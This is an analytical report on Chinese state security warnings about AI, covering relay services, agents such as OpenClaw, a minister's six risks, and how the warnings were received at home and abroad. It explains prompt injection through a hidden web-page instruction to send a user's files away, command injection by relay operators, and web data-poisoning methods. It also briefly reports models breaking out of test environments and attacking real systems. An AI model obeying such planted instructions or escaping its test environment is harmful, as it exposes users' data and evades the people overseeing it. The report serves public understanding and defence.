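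Any service, foreign or Chinese, that keeps many customers' information in one system can mix it up. Qianxin reported that in January 2025 the British software company Sage suspended the AI assistant in its accounting software because its answers sometimes contained other customers' data, such as invoices. A foreign provider is also subject to foreign law. Chinese authorities have little power over how an American company stores data, and American courts and agencies may be able to demand it. For a Chinese official, this is a better reason to avoid ChatGPT than the old bug, although Global Times does not report that the ministry made this argument.

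Much of the July warning was about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The ministry claimed that security authorities had found hostile foreign forces using fake videos to mislead the Chinese public and cause panic. It repeated the claim in December in almost the same words. Neither warning's press account identifies a video, a date or a country, so the second warning adds no evidence to the first. The ministry also accused unnamed Western countries of running large numbers of social media accounts to inflame disputes over gender and labour, which may well happen but doesn't require AI.

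### Relay services

By June 2026 the ministry was worried about AI relay services, which connect Chinese users to foreign models. A relay forwards each request to the model's provider under an account the relay controls, then passes the answer back to the user.

Chinese developers have good reasons to use a relay. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially serve mainland China, and chinapolicy's *institutionalising open source* describes foreign language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as prohibited there. A relay gets round both obstacles. The Ministry of State Security itself said that relays also let users avoid switching between services, pay through ordinary Chinese payment channels, and often pay less than the official price.

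Quality matters too, especially in programming. At the time of the warning, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top six places on a coding index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Jiang reported. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max was the best Chinese model, followed by DeepSeek's V4 Pro. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, where Jiang's article appeared.)

The relay has to read each request to forward it, so it can see the contents even when the developer's connection to it is encrypted against others on the network. If the request goes on to a foreign model, the provider abroad also receives the contents, and the user is trusting two companies. Programmers are particularly exposed because a coding assistant may send large parts of a program, along with any passwords left in it.

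The ministry warned that some relays keep users' data without adequate encryption and that the data could leak or be sold. It also warned of backdoors that could be used to steal accounts and watch developers' devices. This is technically possible because many coding assistants run commands that the model suggests. A dishonest relay operator could add a command to the model's answer, and the developer's computer might run it. Another complaint, that relays secretly replace expensive models with cheaper ones, is about fraud rather than leaks.

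The ministry said that privacy leaks and sales of data happen "from time to time", but it named no relay or victim in the available text or in Jiang's report. There is better evidence of a criminal trade in access to AI models. Researchers found gangs that stole API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's account, and sold access to them for 30 dollars a month, according to a Dark Reading report that Qianxin summarised in February 2025. One gang's system held 55 apparently stolen DeepSeek keys. The ministry attributed the relays' low prices to discounts and bonus credits, but stolen keys could also explain some of them. The report does not connect these gangs with relays in China.

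### OpenClaw and other agents

An AI agent may handle even more data than a relay, because its owner gives it access to files, email or accounts. The ministry warned of cybersecurity and data risks in its OpenClaw manual, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls*. MLex's summary gives no cases or further detail.

The best-known danger for such agents is prompt injection. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise a web page where someone has hidden an instruction for any AI system reading it to send the user's files to a certain address. The model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, and it may follow the hidden instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has permission to open the files.

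Qianxin reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had failed 86 percent of prompt-injection tests. That result applies to the models of early 2025 and is not reliable evidence about the models people were running with OpenClaw a year later. Still, giving an agent access to confidential files is risky when its model's resistance to prompt injection is unknown. If the agent's owner also connects it to a foreign model through a relay, the contents of any file it reads for a task may pass through that relay.

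### The ministry's advice and the rules for government offices

The ministry's advice to ordinary users is mostly basic computer hygiene. Singh reported that in December 2025 it told them to be careful about what they let AI apps access, to keep sensitive material and payment passwords out of online AI tools, and to switch off data sharing and cloud backup where possible. Switching off backup would have prevented the leak in the scanning-app story. The ministry also recommended up-to-date antivirus software and asked people to report AI tools that seemed to steal data or send it abroad. Its advice to delete old chats from time to time offers limited protection, because the provider may keep copies and cannot easily remove text it has already used for training.

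The ministry's advice on relays is to choose authorised platforms, which is hard for anyone who wants to use Claude or GPT. In practice, it steers developers towards Chinese models, and those who need the best coding model have a reason to ignore it.

Officials have more detailed instructions in the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and its economic planning agency issued in October 2025. The guidelines list 13 possible uses of AI in government, from answering the public's questions to predicting disasters. One is help with drafting documents, the task for which staff were tempted to use AI in the ministry's 2024 warning.

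They address that temptation by providing an approved tool. For general tasks such as drafting, departments should use only models that have been tested on the market and filed with the internet regulator. Departments must keep classified information off the internet and install "guardrails" that stop staff from entering state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into unclassified models. AI in classified systems must meet the national secrecy authority's requirements.

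The guidelines also cover the danger that someone could combine separate pieces of information to reveal a secret. The staff in the 2024 warning had overlooked this when they pasted in only extracts. A delivery schedule, a list of job titles and a building plan may each be harmless, but together they could show what a military laboratory is working on. A filter that looks for classified markings would miss this risk.

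The two agencies want fewer and better-run private servers. Provinces may set up models centrally and share them with the governments below them, while counties and smaller units should in principle not build their own. The guidelines also call for identity checks, access controls, regular audits of activity logs and defences against prompt injection. Centralising the models should reduce the number of servers that overworked county offices leave without a password, but a single mistake at provincial level could expose the documents of many offices at once.

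The guidelines are a self-described "basic reference" and set no penalties of their own. They apply to government departments, so they do not cover a private company's unprotected server or a freelance programmer who sends code through a relay.

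## What the warnings mean by AI security, and how they were received

The ministry warns the public about AI while other parts of the Chinese state urge officials and companies to use it more. One doctrine, the *holistic national security concept*, supports both messages. Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader, announced it in April 2014.

### The holistic national security concept

In Xi's formula, the people's security is the purpose, political security is the root and economic security is the foundation. Military, cultural and social security serve as safeguards. Political security mainly means keeping the Party in power and preserving its system and ideology. Purbrick finds the same priority throughout the ministry's WeChat posts, which treat the Party's security as the basis for everything else.

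China's 2015 National Security Law defines national security as a condition in which the state's political power, sovereignty, unity and territory, the people's welfare, sustainable development and "other major interests" are relatively free from danger. The definition also includes the ability to keep them that way. "Other major interests" could mean almost anything, and the list of fields counted as part of national security has kept growing. Xi named 11 in 2014, and an official 2022 study guide listed 20, including AI and data.

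Political security comes first when the Party's interests conflict with the people's, although the official position is that they never do. For example, Chinese censors remove accurate accounts of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A chatbot answer that repeated one would be accurate but would still endanger political security as the Party understands it. Material can therefore count as harmful because it is false, like an invented cure, or because it is politically unwelcome.

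The AI warnings deal first with political security, then with data sovereignty, meaning the state's claim to control data produced in China, and then with public welfare. Individual posts don't always follow this order. In August 2025 the ministry's examples were market swings, panic and wrong diagnoses, which mostly concern welfare.

The doctrine also gives the state a reason to promote AI, because it treats dependence on foreign technology as a danger. China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reported that Xi called for self-reliance and "healthy and orderly" development at a meeting of the Party leadership in April 2025. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* ("Safeguarding high-quality AI development with high-level security", 2026) calls AI a key variable in national security. On this view, discouraging programmers from using Claude and subsidising a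 Chinese competitor are parts of the same policy.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

State Security Minister Chen Yixin gave the fullest statement of this thinking on 13 September 2026, in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's journal. Chen signed the article as both minister and the ministry's Party secretary, according to Stan's *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (2026). In the opening, carried in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), Chen tells readers to follow the holistic concept "unwaveringly", but much of the early part is about development. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI a strategic industry, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement".

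The Chinese financial news service Gelonghui gives the six risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's state security minister: AI development brings six major risks and challenges"). They come in this order:

1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. Chen adds that more than 500 million people in China use AI products.
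2. Cyberattacks. AI makes it faster and cheaper to find flaws in software and to write programs that exploit them.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies use AI to collect and analyse data, while careless Chinese users send sensitive material abroad through foreign AI products. Agents such as OpenClaw can leak information or let outsiders take control of a device.
4. Unequal technological development. Countries with a lead in AI use export controls, industry standards and closed software to hold others back.
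5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify existing prejudice, nobody knows who is responsible for automated decisions, and the law lags behind.
6. War. AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a central one. Chen's example is the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

Chen mentions data poisoning, the subject of two public warnings, only briefly, under social governance. In April the ministry had suggested that poisoning might involve espionage, but here Chen connects it with social bias. One phrase in a short list doesn't prove a change of mind, but a minister with a good case of foreign poisoning would probably have used it. Chen also claims that data has gone abroad on a large scale through foreign AI products, but gives no figure or example.

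Chen is more specific about cyberattacks, naming two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which machines search for flaws on an industrial scale and AI systems fight one another. Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

The capability is real, though, and Chinese security companies were already alarmed. Ma (2026) reported in *防新型网络攻击，中国启动"磐石之盾"*, a Global Times article on a security conference in June, that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others to find and repair flaws in software that the United States and its allies depend on. Whoever finds a flaw first can repair it or exploit it. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told Ma that China needed its own Mythos, or its networks would once again be transparent to others. The worry makes sense,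 although Zhou sells security products and had a commercial reason to voice it. Chinese companies at the conference launched their own joint programme, the "Rock Shield".

A team of programmers in California has since said that it used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program that could take over millions of WeChat accounts. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report, cites the worm as one reason for growing concern in Beijing.

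Chen leaves out China's own hacking. Martin notes that days before the article, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for software flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The finding shows that attackers in China can use American models too, though it doesn't show that the Chinese state was involved.

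### What is new since 2025

The ministry had already warned about much of what is on Chen's list. Its long article of November 2023 covered AI-assisted cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and it covered deepfakes in July 2025. The named models, the passage on OpenClaw-style agents and the example from Iran are new.

The warnings now list foreign technology controls as a separate security risk. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, connects this with a July speech in which Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security. Xi's own national security doctrine is itself broad, covering 20 fields. Chen also has a practical interest in the controls. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), the ministry set up a working group under him that helped Chinese companies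 obtain and smuggle advanced chips.

The WeChat posts mostly advise individuals, whereas Chen's article proposes measures for the government. These include a national platform to monitor AI risks, stricter security reviews, more research on chips and basic software, and specific laws on AI, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

None of the six headings deals with AI escaping human control. Yet 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported that Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, had put that danger second on a list of five AI risks on 1 September. Wang listed AI's technical weaknesses first, such as untraceable errors, followed by models that had broken out of test environments and attacked real systems. Foreign "technological hegemony" came last, and political security had no heading of its own. The day after Chen's article,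 the regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which included loss of control as a core risk.

The whole government professes the holistic concept, so the doctrine alone can't explain why Chen and Wang chose such different lists. The ministry's job probably explains more, because an agency responsible for catching spies and protecting the Party will look for AI risks related to that work.

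### Reception in China

Zhang Xi, the cyberspace security professor whom China Daily interviewed about the August 2025 warning, went further than the ministry. Zhang pointed to a shortage of Chinese-language training data and the danger of answers that contradict "core socialist values". The Party officially lists twelve of these values, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness, and Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold them since 2023.

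The shortage of Chinese text is a real technical problem, because a model with little of it to learn from will know less about China. It is also a political problem, even without an attacker, because a model that learns mostly from foreign text will pick up foreign opinions, including opinions about the Communist Party. If those opinions count as pollution, better fact-checking won't remove them.

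Zhang also wanted the law to treat data poisoning as a crime. That could deter companies that plant fake reviews but would do little about careless data collection. Shen Yang took the calmer view that even deliberate cases are usually isolated. Nobody has published a count that would test this, but the one well-documented Chinese case, the fake wristband, fits his view better than it fits talk of hostile foreign forces.

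Other commentators mostly amplified the warnings, as Beijing Review's column did, or refined them. The engineers who spoke to the Chinese press about the April 2026 warning, such as Xiao Xinguang of Antiy, were more useful.

Chinese scientists can also discuss AI risk without mentioning spies. At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, speakers talked about unreliable systems, unclear responsibility and widening inequality, according to China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026) ("AI safety risks become prominent"). Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin University, said that current models display fewer than 30 of the 176 kinds of bad human behaviour that Zeng's team has catalogued. Zeng thinks many risks have yet to appear. The speakers' concerns were much closer to Wang's list than to Chen's, though they were not replying to the ministry.

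Shen's remark is about the closest thing to public scepticism in the Chinese reception. No prominent Chinese commentator seems to have challenged the ministry's figures or asked it to prove its cases. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, told AFP that disputes over AI safety "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China". Questioning a secret police agency is riskier still, and state newspapers would be unlikely to print such criticism. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that people agree. Demand for relay services may be a better sign of what programmers think, although it could equally mean that they believe the warnings and accept the risk.

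### Reception abroad

Purbrick gives the most critical Western reading of the posts, arguing that they encourage paranoia about foreigners and hostility towards the United States. Purbrick thinks their sensational style is meant to convince citizens that they face a constant threat, but also sees the posts as an attempt to win legitimacy. In this the ministry is copying security services in other countries, which use social media to look more professional and approachable.

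In a footnote to the study, Purbrick concludes that the ministry's paranoia is "warranted", citing two polished recruitment videos aimed at Chinese citizens that the Central Intelligence Agency released in May 2025. The ministry does have real opponents, but that doesn't make any particular anonymous story true.

Purbrick wrote about the posts in general. Among the AI warnings, the reading fits the claims about hostile foreign deepfakes. It fits the August 2025 warning less well, since the press accounts of it mention no foreign enemy, and it hardly applies to advice about passwords on private servers.

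Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, covers the warnings in its digests alongside other government news. That is a sensible way for businesses to read them, since a warning may show what regulators will ask about next. The ministry isn't always first, though, as the internet regulator had turned its attention to AI poisoning two months before the ministry's April 2026 warning.

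TechRadar used the phrase "the great AI Irony" in its headline on the relay warning of June 2026. The charge is partly fair, because Western governments had been telling their own officials for more than a year not to trust DeepSeek with data, and China was now telling its developers much the same about unauthorised routes to Claude and GPT. But the two positions are consistent, since each government fears providers that answer to the other.

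Chen's article drew more attention than any of the posts. According to Bloomberg's report, Chen sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. Halter's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) ("Xi's great fear of AI"), an introduction to a French translation of the article, describes the Party's chief worry as losing political control. Halter also notes that Chen uses all the conventions of official language. Both readings therefore call for some caution, because a Chinese minister would put political security first in an article on almost any subject.

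Analysts quoted by AFP described broader government worries. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said that Beijing sees AI much like electricity or the car, as very useful and manageable through regulation, and "not a 'god-in-a-box'". Tse added that recent incidents and the speed of progress have nonetheless made AI a higher priority. Xu thought that agents acting without human oversight would rank very high among the government's concerns. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that China and the United States are moving towards a shared understanding of the risks, but that China fears "security" may be used to hold back its technology.

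Chen's ranking supports Halter, while the internet regulator's list supports Tse and Xu. Foreign readers who take Chen's article as the view of "China" will miss the difference between him and the regulator.

### How Western agencies warn

In May 2025, about ten weeks before the ministry's warning on polluted data, the US National Security Agency published guidance on the same subject with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies described two ways to poison data from the web. Many public datasets are only lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired web address on such a list and put new content there. An attacker can also change an online encyclopedia shortly before a scheduled copy, and the copy will preserve the change even if editors undo it minutes later.

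The agencies recommended that developers record where data comes from and use cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints that change whenever someone alters a file. Like the ministry, they counted inaccurate and biased data as problems alongside deliberate attacks, so the broad idea of data pollution is not unique to China. But an engineer could act on the American guidance the same day, while the ministry's August post offered only general remedies.

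Both sides also distrust foreign suppliers. In July 2025 the Czech cybersecurity agency issued a formal warning about DeepSeek's products, citing how the company transmits and handles data, how much it collects, and Chinese laws that can force companies to cooperate with the state. The agency exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them on its own equipment without contact with the company's servers. This rule is narrower and more useful than a general suspicion of foreign AI. Still, much of the Czech case, like much of the ministry's, concerns what a foreign government *could* do with the data.

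Some Western governments also worry about the ideological slant of chatbots. Estonia's foreign intelligence service treated it as a security matter in its 2026 report, which warned that DeepSeek can carry Chinese propaganda into its answers. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", although this was a purchasing rule rather than an intelligence warning. China goes much further. It requires its chatbots to uphold the ruling party's values, which Estonia does not, and its idea of security covers citizens' criticism of their own rulers as well as foreign propaganda.

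The agencies also differ in how much they let outsiders check. The American guidance describes attacks in enough detail for a specialist to test them, and the Czech agency published its reasons for singling out one company. The ministry has cited unnamed "research" and told stories about people nobody can trace. Western agencies also keep secrets, and they can warn of things that have not yet happened. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that advanced AI could transform cyberattacks within months. Martin writes that by mid-September reports of software flaws had reached record numbers, but attacks had not risen to match.

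Journalists can report it when a Western agency makes a mistake or breaks its own rules, as Politico did with the acting head of CISA, but a Chinese newspaper could hardly publish a similar story about Chen.
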